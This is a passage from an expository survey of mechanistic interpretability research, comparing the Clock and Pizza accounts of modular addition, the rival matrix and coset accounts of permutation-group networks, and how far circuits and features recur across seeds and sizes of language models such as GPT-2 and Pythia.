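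Which numbers count as "near" depends on the frequency. For sums modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same height at 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6. These numbers form a *coset*, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by some factor of the modulus. Since 67 is prime, the same wave modulo 67 does not repeat exactly every 6 numbers. Its height is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.89 at 30 and 0.59 at 60. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers like this, each one step from the next around the circle, an *approximate coset*.

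Cosets are useful for addition because of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose we want 50 + 51 modulo 91. Since 91 is 7 × 13, we can work with remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13:

- Dividing by 7, 50 leaves 1 and 51 leaves 2, so the answer leaves 3. It must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on.
- Dividing by 13, 50 leaves 11 and 51 leaves 12. These add up to 23, so the answer leaves 10. It must be one of 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on.

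The only number below 91 on both lists is 10, which equals 101 − 91. By the theorem, there is exactly one such number whenever the factors have no common divisor greater than 1.

A prime like 59 or 113 can't be split up in this way. The hypothesis is that networks do something similar with approximate cosets, a method McCracken and colleagues call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a rough neighbourhood, and with several frequencies, only the right answer is clearly in all the neighbourhoods. The network finds it by adding up scores rather than comparing lists, and the right answer is the one that gets a high score from every frequency.

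They also worked out how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random for sums modulo *n*, and scores each answer by adding up the cosines. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, this requires six frequencies for sums modulo 113 and thirteen for sums modulo a million. The number grows with the logarithm of *n*, as does the number of factors that the exact theorem could use. A few frequencies are therefore enough for a comfortable margin, but a network doesn't have to use that many, since a single frequency would also put the right answer first by a narrow margin. McCracken and colleagues found that networks rarely used only one frequency, and that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

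The experiments covered transformers of both the Clock and Pizza designs and *multilayer perceptrons*, which have layers of neurons but no attention. All had one to four layers. Replacing the values entering the first layer's neurons with the simple formula usually didn't reduce accuracy. In the multilayer perceptrons, this worked in later layers too. When the modulus was 66, every design favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, as one would expect if the networks computed something like what the exact theorem describes where they could.

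Some networks don't fit the whole description. Multilayer perceptrons with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding use about *n*/2 frequencies, which is all of them, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding an embedding or a second layer reduces the number so much. In the later layers of transformers, some neurons respond directly to *a* + *b*, as in the Clock. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports multilayer perceptrons whose input weights follow square waves, which jump between two values, rather than smooth ones. The relation between input and output still held, in that a neuron with constants *s* and *t* favoured answers near *s* + *t*.

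The term "approximate coset" also adds less than it might seem to. An approximate coset can extend any number of steps around the circle, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron with a sinusoidal response satisfies their theorem about cosets. The substantial finding is that the neurons are sinusoidal. This could easily have been false, since a network that memorized a table of answers would not need such neurons.

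### A disc in both networks

The simple neuron formula seems to conflict with the Clock. Under the formula, the value that enters a neuron is one function of *a* plus one function of *b*, so the attention heads can't have multiplied *a* by *b*. Nanda and colleagues described most neurons with products of two sines or cosines. But they fitted the neurons' activations, and the nonlinear step can introduce products that were not in the input, so their description may be compatible with the formula.

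Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, tested this on the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had put online. They grouped the neurons by frequency and recorded the values entering each group for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. This makes each pair a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In the Clock, all pairs with the same sum should fall on the same point, and these points should form a circle. In the Pizza, the points should fill a disc, with pairs like 8 and 6 near the rim and opposite pairs at the centre.

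Both networks produced a disc. In each, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the two discs were nearly identical. The neurons in the supposed Clock also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, a pattern Zhong and colleagues had considered distinctive of the Pizza.

The researchers also trained networks that receive the two embeddings *concatenated* (placed end to end), so the neurons can weight each number separately. In these networks, the points formed a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, instead of a disc. The torus spanned four dimensions, each with about a quarter of the variance. A torus keeps the angles of *a* and *b* separate, so no pair is mapped to the centre.

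The difference comes from the constants *s* and *t* in the neuron formula. The points form a disc if *s* and *t* are equal in every neuron, and a torus if they vary independently. Adding the coordinates of *a* to those of *b* turns the torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore regard all these networks as different ways to map the torus, which represents the two inputs, to a circle, which represents their sum.

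To see how general this was, the researchers trained 703 networks of each design and found the pair of numbers, *a* and *b*, to which each neuron responded most. With constant and with learned attention, *a* was mostly close to *b*. On a measure where 0 means identical, the distributions of these pairs for the two attention designs were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while both were 0.17 to 0.21 from the distribution for networks with concatenated inputs. The researchers also identified the shapes by counting their holes. A disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops and a hollow interior. With either kind of attention, the first layer usually had a disc, and later layers in deeper networks had a disc or a circle.

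They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their theorem about discs and tori does not establish this by itself, because it assumes the simple neuron formula, which already excludes the Clock. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the formula fits trained networks, and some of their results suggest it doesn't fit perfectly. In the networks with learned attention, some first-layer neurons combined the simple formula with a second term that depends on *a* + *b*, much as the Clock requires. The researchers describe attention in these networks as a weak nonlinearity that contributes a little multiplication.

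Gradient symmetry also separated the two attention designs fairly well, even when calculated for every combination of inputs and answers rather than a sample of 100. The designs were 0.78 apart on the same scale as before, but they overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify a single network. Both designs were even further from networks that simply add the embeddings, which is surprising if they simply add the embeddings too. It is also not obvious why the accuracy of the supposed Clock with only one circle did not depend on distance, if its neurons receive a disc. Two dimensions can hold 99 per cent of the variance and still leave out something that affects the answer.

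In the abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, much the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) makes the more moderate claim that both designs contain both patterns, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the final scores. This seems the safer reading of the evidence.

### How neurons can multiply

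*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) supports the idea that neurons do most of the multiplying, even in networks with learned attention. Exoo, Bietti and Sous trained a two-layer transformer on sums modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers. Given "b 17" and later "b + 19", for example, it had to answer 36. The attention heads learned to find the right two numbers, and the input to the neurons was almost exactly the sum of a separate contribution from each. Linear *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, could read off the answer after the neurons but not before them. The values entering the neurons matched the simple formula almost perfectly.

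In a Clock, the angle of the sum should already be available before the neurons, so this network was not a Clock. Exoo and colleagues were studying how networks combine skills, not trying to settle this dispute, so their result is useful as independent evidence. It is only a small amount of evidence, because they analysed a single training run.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied networks without attention, which add the two inputs and pass the result through 512 neurons. After training, the researchers replaced the neurons' nonlinear function with others. The networks still got every sum right when the neurons took absolute values or squares, but got nearly every sum wrong when they took cubes or applied no nonlinear function. The outcome depended on whether the new function treats *x* and −*x* alike, as absolute values and squares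 do but cubes do not.

The version with squares is interesting because neurons can multiply by squaring. Once the neurons' errors cancel, the score from each frequency is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Pizza's score with a square in place of the absolute value. A little trigonometry turns it into a sum of three terms:

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

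The first term is half the Clock's score. The other two peak at the wrong answers 2*a* and 2*b*, which for 8 + 6 modulo 12 are 4 and 0. He and colleagues show that when a network uses all the frequencies equally, these two terms produce false peaks half as high as the true one, so the right answer still has the highest score. For 1 + 7 on a single circle, both terms peak at 2, directly opposite the right answer, 8, and they cancel the first term completely. So one can describe this network either as a Pizza with a slightly different extra factor or as a Clock that multiplies by squaring and has two unwanted terms left over.

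### Facts and abstraction

The dispute is partly factual. The Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, requires attention to produce the angle of the sum before the neurons act. On current evidence, the neurons mostly produce this angle in the networks examined so far, and attention contributes a small amount that varies from network to network. Replacing the values entering the neurons of a supposed Clock with the simple formula usually left accuracy unchanged, but a network can keep its accuracy while its scores change a good deal. A more direct test would be to remove the part of those values that depends on *a* + *b* and measure how the scores change.

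The other part of the dispute is about how abstract a description can be and still describe an algorithm, which no measurement can settle. Suppose the algorithm is "place the numbers on several circles, find the angle of the sum on each, and add up the scores". Then Clocks and Pizzas share it, since both produce an angle for *a* + *b*. If the algorithm also includes how to find the angle, they differ, because the Clock multiplies coordinates, while the Pizza averages points and takes absolute values. McCracken and colleagues treat this as an implementation detail, like the choice between a linked list and a queue. Zhong and colleagues treat it as the main difference between the algorithms, and one consequence is that only the Pizza has trouble with opposite pairs. Usage is also unsettled, as *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still presents the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms while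 citing the work that unifies them.

McCracken and colleagues seem unsure how to classify what the networks share. They call it a "universal abstract algorithm", but in an appendix they place it at Marr's computational level, where any two networks that give the right answers are alike. Their description is more specific than that, because it requires sinusoidal neurons at several frequencies, but it is much less specific about the intermediate steps than either the Clock or the Pizza.

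The two attempts at unification also affect the argument about explanation differently. McCracken and colleagues allow that Clock and Pizza circuits may be very different and claim only that they carry out the same abstract algorithm, which is the kind of case the argument relies on. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim that the internal representations are the same too. If they are right, Clocks and Pizzas are no longer an example of one algorithm with different realizations, because the circuits hardly differ. A better example might then be the networks with concatenated inputs, which keep the two angles separate on a torus, handle opposite pairs without difficulty, and still produce the same circle of answers.

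## Permutation groups: rival algorithms for the same networks

In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues reported that small networks learn to combine permutations by multiplying matrices, and based their case for weak universality on this result. A year later another team trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no matrix multiplication in it, except in the trivial case of multiplying single numbers. This dispute is about whether the original interpretation was right, whereas the one over the Clock and the Pizza was partly about how much detail to include in an algorithm.

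### Groups, cosets and matrices

The numbers 0 to 112 form a *group* under addition modulo 113. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. The operation has to be associative, one member has to leave every member unchanged when combined with it (here 0), and each member needs an inverse that cancels it (for 5, this is 108).

A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a fixed number of items. One permutation of three items swaps the first two places, and another swaps the last two. Applying them in that order turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. The opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so the order matters, unlike in addition. The 120 permutations of five items form a group called S5, and the 720 permutations of six items form S6.

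The network receives only arbitrary labels for two permutations, *a* and *b*, and has to output the label of *ab*, which by convention means doing *b* first and then *a*. In S5 there are 120 possible answers and 14,400 pairs, and the network is trained on only some of the pairs.

A *subgroup* is a part of a group that is itself a group. For example, 24 of the permutations in S5 leave the item in place 1 where it is, and combining any two of them gives another of the 24. The other 96 fall into four sets of 24, depending on whether they move that item to place 2, 3, 4 or 5. The subgroup and these four sets are its five *cosets*. Sorting the permutations by which item they bring to place 1 also gives five cosets. Another subgroup consists of the 60 *even* permutations, those that can be built from an even number of swaps. Its two cosets are the even permutations and the odd permutations.

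A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. For three items, the swap of the first two places becomes the matrix with rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which turns the column (A, B, C) into (B, A, C). The sign representation is much smaller. It assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, so it loses most of the information about which permutation was applied.

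A representation is *irreducible* if it doesn't split into smaller ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations, including the sign and the four-dimensional standard representation, which is what remains of the 5 × 5 permutation matrices after removing the one direction that no permutation changes. In modular addition, the irreducible representations are rotations, one for each frequency.

### Multiplying matrices

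The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed works for any finite group. With ρ as the representation and c⁻¹ as the inverse of *c*, it goes as follows:

1. Convert *a* and *b* into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer *c* by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal.

If *c* is the right answer, the product in the last step is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. With 5 × 5 permutation matrices, the trace counts the items that *ab* and *c* move to the same place. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. With the standard representation, every score is 1 lower. The sign representation gives the top score to 60 permutations, so it can't solve the task alone. For modular addition, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's score.

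They examined one S5 network in detail, which had 128 neurons and used the sign and standard representations. The two traces together accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in its output scores, and replacing the scores with this approximation cut the loss by 70 per cent. Seven neurons dealt with the sign representation, 119 with the standard representation, and two never fired. In the standard neurons, the entries of ρ(ab) accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance, but deleting them raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting the rest made no difference.

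The activations contained ρ(ab), and the network depended on it, but this doesn't establish that the network obtained it by multiplying matrices. The researchers worked out how neurons could do the multiplication only for one-dimensional representations, where it means multiplying two numbers.

They then trained 56 networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S5, S6, and the even permutations in S5. Each group had four seeds of a transformer and four of a simpler network without attention. On average, the representations a network used accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variance in its input and output weights. Removing the predicted traces from the output scores made every set of networks worse than guessing. Keeping only those traces worked well for S5 and S6 but less well for modular addition, where it raised the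 average loss of the modulo 118 transformers from about 0.0000002 to 0.26.

The networks learned different sets of representations. Across 50 seeds on S5, the sign and standard representations were the most common. A second four-dimensional representation and two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the two four-dimensional representations to be equally common, but the networks learned the standard one more often, even though the other performs better for a given size of weights. They concluded that the networks implemented the same algorithm with different circuits, which supports weak universality and counts against strong universality.

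### Ruling out answers with cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same network design to train 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. They noticed that the input to one neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup with 20 members. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6 for the best match to each neuron. For over 99 per cent of the neurons, the input varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all permutations, and usually it hardly varied at all within them. Removing the neurons that matched no subgroup did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

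The simplest example is a neuron that detects odd results. It receives 1 if *a* is even and −1 if *a* is odd. It also receives −1 if *b* is even and 1 if *b* is odd. It then adds the two numbers and replaces a negative sum with zero.

| *a* | *b* | From *a* | From *b* | Sum | Activation | *ab* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Odd |
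| Odd | Even | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Even |

When this neuron fires, *ab* must be odd, so the network can lower the scores of all 60 even permutations. When it doesn't fire, *ab* could be even or odd. A second neuron with all the signs reversed covers the case this one misses.

Other neurons do something similar with places. One neuron tests whether *ab* moves the item in place 5 to place 1. Suppose *b* moves that item to place *j*, and *a* moves the item in place *k* to place 1. Then *ab* moves the item from 5 to 1 exactly when *j* = *k*. As *k* goes from 1 to 5, the neuron's input from *a* is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. As *j* goes from 1 to 5, its input from *b* is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The sum is 2(*j* − *k*), which is zero only when *j* = *k*. If the neuron fires, the network can rule out the 24 permutations that move 5 to 1. There are 25 such pairs of places, and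 testing all of them is enough to identify any permutation in S5.

These circuits also varied from seed to seed. Every network had a few neurons for the sign and at least a few for places, but many also used other subgroups, some with only one or two neurons. Stander and colleagues state that any subgroup they found, except the even permutations, could solve the whole task with enough neurons. Their results therefore also fit weak universality, though with a different algorithm.

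### Why both interpretations fit

Counting cosets and taking traces can give the same scores. The trace of the permutation matrix for *abc*⁻¹ counts the items that *ab* and *c* move to the same place, and each such item corresponds to a coset that contains both *ab* and *c*. A network that compares cosets can therefore produce scores that correlate with traces, even if it never multiplies matrices.

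The weights are ambiguous for a related reason. Any list of 120 numbers that depends only on where a permutation moves one item is a combination of the standard representation and a constant. Someone who looks for representations in such weights will find the standard one, and deleting it will also delete the information about cosets.

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the original evidence fits their own account equally well, and they couldn't reproduce the rest. Apart from the sign representation, they found no table of matrices in the weights and no evidence that the neurons multiplied matrices. They also point out that S5 has far more subgroups than irreducible representations, so the two can't correspond one to one. Neurons for the same ten-member subgroup were concentrated on one representation in some runs and on a different one in others. Under the matrix account, these would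 be different circuits, although they behave identically.

They also tested their account with interventions. Swapping the network's input weights for *a* and *b* reduced accuracy to about 1 per cent. Reversing the sign of one set of inputs to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both sets left it at 100 per cent. Replacing the neurons' nonlinear function with the absolute value lowered the loss, as one would expect if all that mattered was whether the two inputs cancelled.

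Passing these tests turned out to be only weak evidence for the coset account, though failing them could have shown it was wrong. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on 128 networks that added modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from itself and zero, so the networks can't have used exact cosets (approximate cosets are one proposed link between the two tasks). Every intervention still changed performance in the same direction as before. Taking the absolute value, for instance, lowered the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045.

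### A combined account

Wu and colleagues proposed that the earlier teams had each described part of the same structure. The standard representation of S5 has five evenly spaced vectors, one for each place, and each permutation's matrix shuffles them. The permutations that move a given vector to the same position form a coset. If a neuron's input weights come from applying these matrices to one of the vectors, the weights are built from matrix entries and are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues also proved that weights with both properties must come from a set of vectors that the matrices shuffle.

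What neither team had described was how the neurons fit together. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues found, there is a neuron for every pair of vectors *u* and *u*′ in the set, and the score of an answer *c* is

−Σ (u · ρ(c)u′) × max(0, u · ρ(a)v − v · ρ(b)u′)

The sum runs over all the pairs, and *v* is the same in every neuron. In the example with places 5 and 1, *u*′ represents place 5, *u* represents place 1, and *v* is the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4. The first factor picks out the answers that move 5 to 1 (up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking), and the second factor is the neuron's activation, so the neuron penalizes those answers whenever it fires.

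Because *v* is the same throughout, the 25 neurons are enough without sign-reversed copies. Each answer can receive up to five penalties, one for each place it moves an item from. For the right answer, all five differences are zero. For a wrong answer, the differences compare the same five numbers in two different orders, so they add up to zero without all being zero. At least one must be positive, so the answer gets a penalty.

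This algorithm differs from matrix multiplication. The trace gives the same score to every answer that differs from the right one by a single swap, but with the list above, the penalty for such an answer ranges from 2 to 8, depending on the swap. In principle, one could use this difference to tell the two algorithms apart.

The combined account may also explain why networks across the 50 seeds learned the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the other representation needs a set of at least ten vectors, and so at least 10² = 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues note that the size of the smallest set is a better predictor than dimension of how often networks learn a representation.

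### Turning an interpretation into a proof

Wu and colleagues also wanted a stricter test than interventions. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the interpretation to build an idealized network that follows the circuit exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is above the runner-up's in the idealized network. The formula treats all pairs of permutations alike, so checking one pair is enough.
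3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones for each pair.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of these right.

The share of pairs in the last step is a proved lower bound on accuracy. A mistaken interpretation can make the bound low, but not false. Trying every pair gives the exact accuracy, but it takes longer and involves no understanding of the network.

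They trained 100 networks on S5 and compared three methods:

| Method | Average proved accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |

The bound averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. On inspection, 45 networks departed from the combined account, either because *v* varied between neurons or because some pairs of vectors were missing. Among the other 55, the bound averaged 91.7 per cent. The account fitted smaller groups less well, failing for 48 per cent of the networks trained on permutations of four items and 78 per cent of those trained on the even permutations of five.

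The zeros for the coset account don't refute it. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal description into a calculation, and they acknowledge that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But the coset account leaves a lot unspecified, such as which values the neurons assign to each coset, and a proof has to allow for the worst case. The original matrix account didn't produce a useful bound either, because it left the neurons' nonlinear step unexplained.

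### Later work

Research since then has mostly supported the role of representations without settling how networks use them. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified network whose neurons square their inputs and which trains on every pair. They proved that, for any finite group and under an approximation that holds early in training, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation (paired with its mirror image where the two differ). The neuron's weights also take the form u · ρ(a)v, as Wu and colleagues had observed. But the theorem doesn't require *u* to belong to a small set that the matrices shuffle, the condition that produces cosets in S5.

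In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) studied *grokking*, the long delay between memorizing the training examples and getting new ones right. They showed that one can calculate from the group alone which information the input weights need to keep. For S5 this is a 16-dimensional part of a 120-dimensional space, and it can come from either of the two four-dimensional representations. When they confined the input weights to either of these parts from the start, the median time to reach 95 per cent test accuracy fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. A network whose input weights keep only the sign can't get more than one pair in 60 right. These results concern only what the input weights preserve, so they are compatible with both algorithms that use matrices and algorithms that use cosets.

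Even networks that use the same representations can combine them in different steps. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied products of several group elements, such as *abcd*. They proved that two-layer networks, which have to combine all the elements at once, learn one irreducible representation at a time. The number of neurons these networks need grows exponentially with the sequence's length. They also constructed a recurrent network that finds *ab*, then *abc*, then *abcd*, and a deeper network that finds *ab* and *cd* in parallel before combining them. The recurrent network has an intermediate variable for *abc* and the deeper one doesn't, so they use different algorithms unless the description of the algorithm leaves out the order of the steps.

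### Why more seeds don't settle it

Chughtai and colleagues found signs of matrix multiplication in 56 networks, and Stander and colleagues found signs of coset circuits in 228. If a test can't distinguish two algorithms in one network, running it on hundreds more won't help. Training with more seeds can show whether one run was unusual, but not whether researchers have misunderstood what the test measures. Any errors in interpreting the networks therefore carry over to the claim that they share an algorithm.

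Both teams found the pattern of weak universality, so it doesn't favour either interpretation. The networks' weights did show similarities across seeds. In all 100 S5 networks that Wu and colleagues examined, the neurons were specialized for single representations and their input weights were nearly constant on cosets. But these are similarities between circuits, and the argument about explanation depends on a shared algorithm.

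The proved bounds are the best evidence for a shared algorithm, but they are high for only about half of those networks. The rest also combine permutations almost perfectly, so the combined account can't yet explain the success of the whole group. Some of them may have learned a poorer version of the same circuit, since networks in which *v* varies tend to have higher losses and larger weights. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs approximate the sum in some other way. Whether that counts as the same algorithm depends on whether its definition requires the full set of pairs.

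## Language models across seeds, sizes and architectures

Networks that add numbers or combine permutations learn a single task with exact answers. A language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in billions of words of text, and in doing so learns many tasks. Two language models could therefore share an algorithm for one task but not for another. Nobody can write down a whole language model as an algorithm, so researchers mostly compare parts, such as neurons, features and attention heads, or the circuits for a few simple tasks. How much similarity they find depends heavily on which of these they compare.

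### Different seeds

Some attention heads recur much more reliably than others across models that differ only in their seed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 26 designs, the largest of which was the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They trained 50 copies of each smaller design and five of each 12-layer design, each from a different seed.

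For each token in a text, an attention head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, which determines how much information the head takes from each. These weights form a grid with the same rows and columns in every copy, so the researchers could compare heads directly. Using 100 prompts, they found the most similar head to each head in the same layer of every other copy, then averaged the similarities. In an eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had a larger drop in their middle layers. Allowing matches between different layers raised the scores only slightly.

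Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads score above zero, and a score of 0.70 is therefore less impressive than it may sound. Redundancy may also partly explain the high scores in early layers. Heads there resemble their neighbours more than heads in the middle layers do, so each has more chances of a good match.

When Bali and colleagues switched to a version of the training method that steadily shrinks the weights, heads in the deeper models became considerably more alike across seeds, while the models' predictions stayed about as good. How much circuits vary therefore depends partly on training choices, and the claim that networks' circuits differ may hold for models trained one way and be much weaker for models trained another way.

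The residual stream, which the heads read from and write to, was more similar across seeds than the heads themselves. This comparison is loose, because the similarity measure used for the stream ignores rotations and the one used for the heads is stricter. But the result fits McCann's finding that much of the difference between separately trained transformers is a rotation. It supports representational universality, but only partial universality of implementation. It is only weak evidence about algorithms, since an attention grid records which positions a head attends to but not what information it passes on.

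Single neurons recur much less often. Gurnee and colleagues' 2024 comparison of GPT-2 models found counterparts for only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons. They recorded activations over 100 million tokens, looked for each neuron's best match in four other models, and subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the other models' neurons together. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons still had an average correlation above 0.5. These neurons usually had clear functions. Some fired on a particular letter, one fired after commas, and another made the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. Implementation universality therefore holds for a small minority of neurons, though the rest might still carry the same features in different combinations.

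Models with different seeds also differ more in their individual answers than in their overall accuracy. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, giving ten seeds per size including the originals. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss spiked during training. But on individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds was only about halfway between chance and perfect. For questions with four options, each chosen equally often, this would mean two models giving the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

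This falls short of functional universality. An algorithm that two models share cannot explain why one answers a question correctly and the other does not. Larger models that answer nearly every question correctly would have to agree more often.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes to read seven kinds of linguistic information from the models, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places. The probes did about equally well across seeds, and the information appeared at about the same stages of training. This supports representational universality in the sense that the models contain the same information. But each model had its own probes, so the models could still encode or use the information differently.

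### Features that depend on the tool

Sparse autoencoders can find features that are spread over many neurons, which should make them better than single neurons for comparing models. But training an autoencoder also depends on a random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations of the same model, changing only this seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two directions that detect the feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and so did the two that write it back.

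Two autoencoders trained on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters shared only 42 per cent of their roughly 33,000 features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, shared 30 per cent. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were not just noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. The overlap was higher for smaller autoencoders and for an older design that penalizes the total activation of all features.

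These results each concern a single model, so they are not evidence against universality between models. But they mean that two models could appear to have different features only because the autoencoders differed. As with searches for circuits, a comparison between models needs a baseline from repeated runs on the same model.

### How GPT-2 finds the indirect object

To find out whether models share an algorithm, we have to trace how their parts work together on a task. The best-studied task in language models is indirect object identification, for example completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

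Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. The model prefers the right name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and 26 of its 144 attention heads do most of the work:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* look back at the first one and signal that the name has already occurred. *Induction heads*, the heads that continue repeated passages, provide a similar signal.
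2. At "to", *S-inhibition heads* (the S stands for subject) pick up this signal and tell the next group of heads to avoid "John".
3. *Name-mover heads* look back at the names. Because of the previous step they look mostly at "Mary", and they copy whatever they look at to the output.

The researchers found these steps by working backwards from the output with a method called *path patching*. They replaced what one head sends to another, or to the output, with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. They also tested whether the name movers copy names in general. When they simulated a name mover attending only to one name, that name was among its top five predictions over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

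The full circuit is more complicated than these steps. If researchers disable the name movers, backup heads take over the copying. Two other heads do the opposite of name movers and lower the score of the names they attend to, which makes the model less confident in the right answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues guess that this prevents large losses when the model is wrong. The circuit they identified also failed the most demanding tests of completeness.

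### The same steps in larger models

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found all the same kinds of head in the larger GPT-2 medium. The main difference was in the heads that lower a name's score. GPT-2 medium had one important head of this kind, which attended only to the second "John" and so made the wrong answer less likely. In the path patching experiments, this head contributed more than any other to the model's preference for the right name.

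Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked how Pythia models performed the task as they trained on 300 billion tokens. Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, whatever the model's size, but individual heads kept changing function after that. In the model with 160 million parameters, for example, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads replaced it, and the model's performance stayed much the same.

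Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads by measuring how much each step depended on the expected kind of head. For the second step, they compared the effect of patching the signals from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers with the effect of patching the signals from every head that influences the name movers. They did this throughout training for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The expected heads generally accounted for over half of the effect at each step, and for over 70 per cent at the last step. These shares didn't change abruptly when individual heads changed function.

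This is some of the best evidence for algorithmic universality in language models, although a share of just over half leaves much unexplained. It is less useful for showing that the algorithm has different realizations. Replacing one name mover head with another that does the same thing would not count as a different realization under Polger and Shapiro's test, and neither would using more heads in larger models, where several heads often share one job.

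The differences between GPT-2 and Pythia are more substantial:

| Job | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the repeated name | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Same | Induction heads, with duplicate-token heads only above 160 million parameters |
| Steer attention away from it | S-inhibition heads | Same | Same |
| Copy the other name | Name movers | Same | Same |
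| Lower a name's score | Acts on all names and hurts overall | Acts on the repeated name and helps | Acts on the repeated name and helps |

Sun and Toneva's congruity scores mostly separated the two families, but one of the two unexpectedly similar pairs was GPT-2 medium and the Pythia model with 160 million parameters. In the last row of the table, GPT-2 medium is also more like Pythia than like GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that the name movers may explain the pair's similarity, though the heads that lower the wrong name's score seem to be another possibility.

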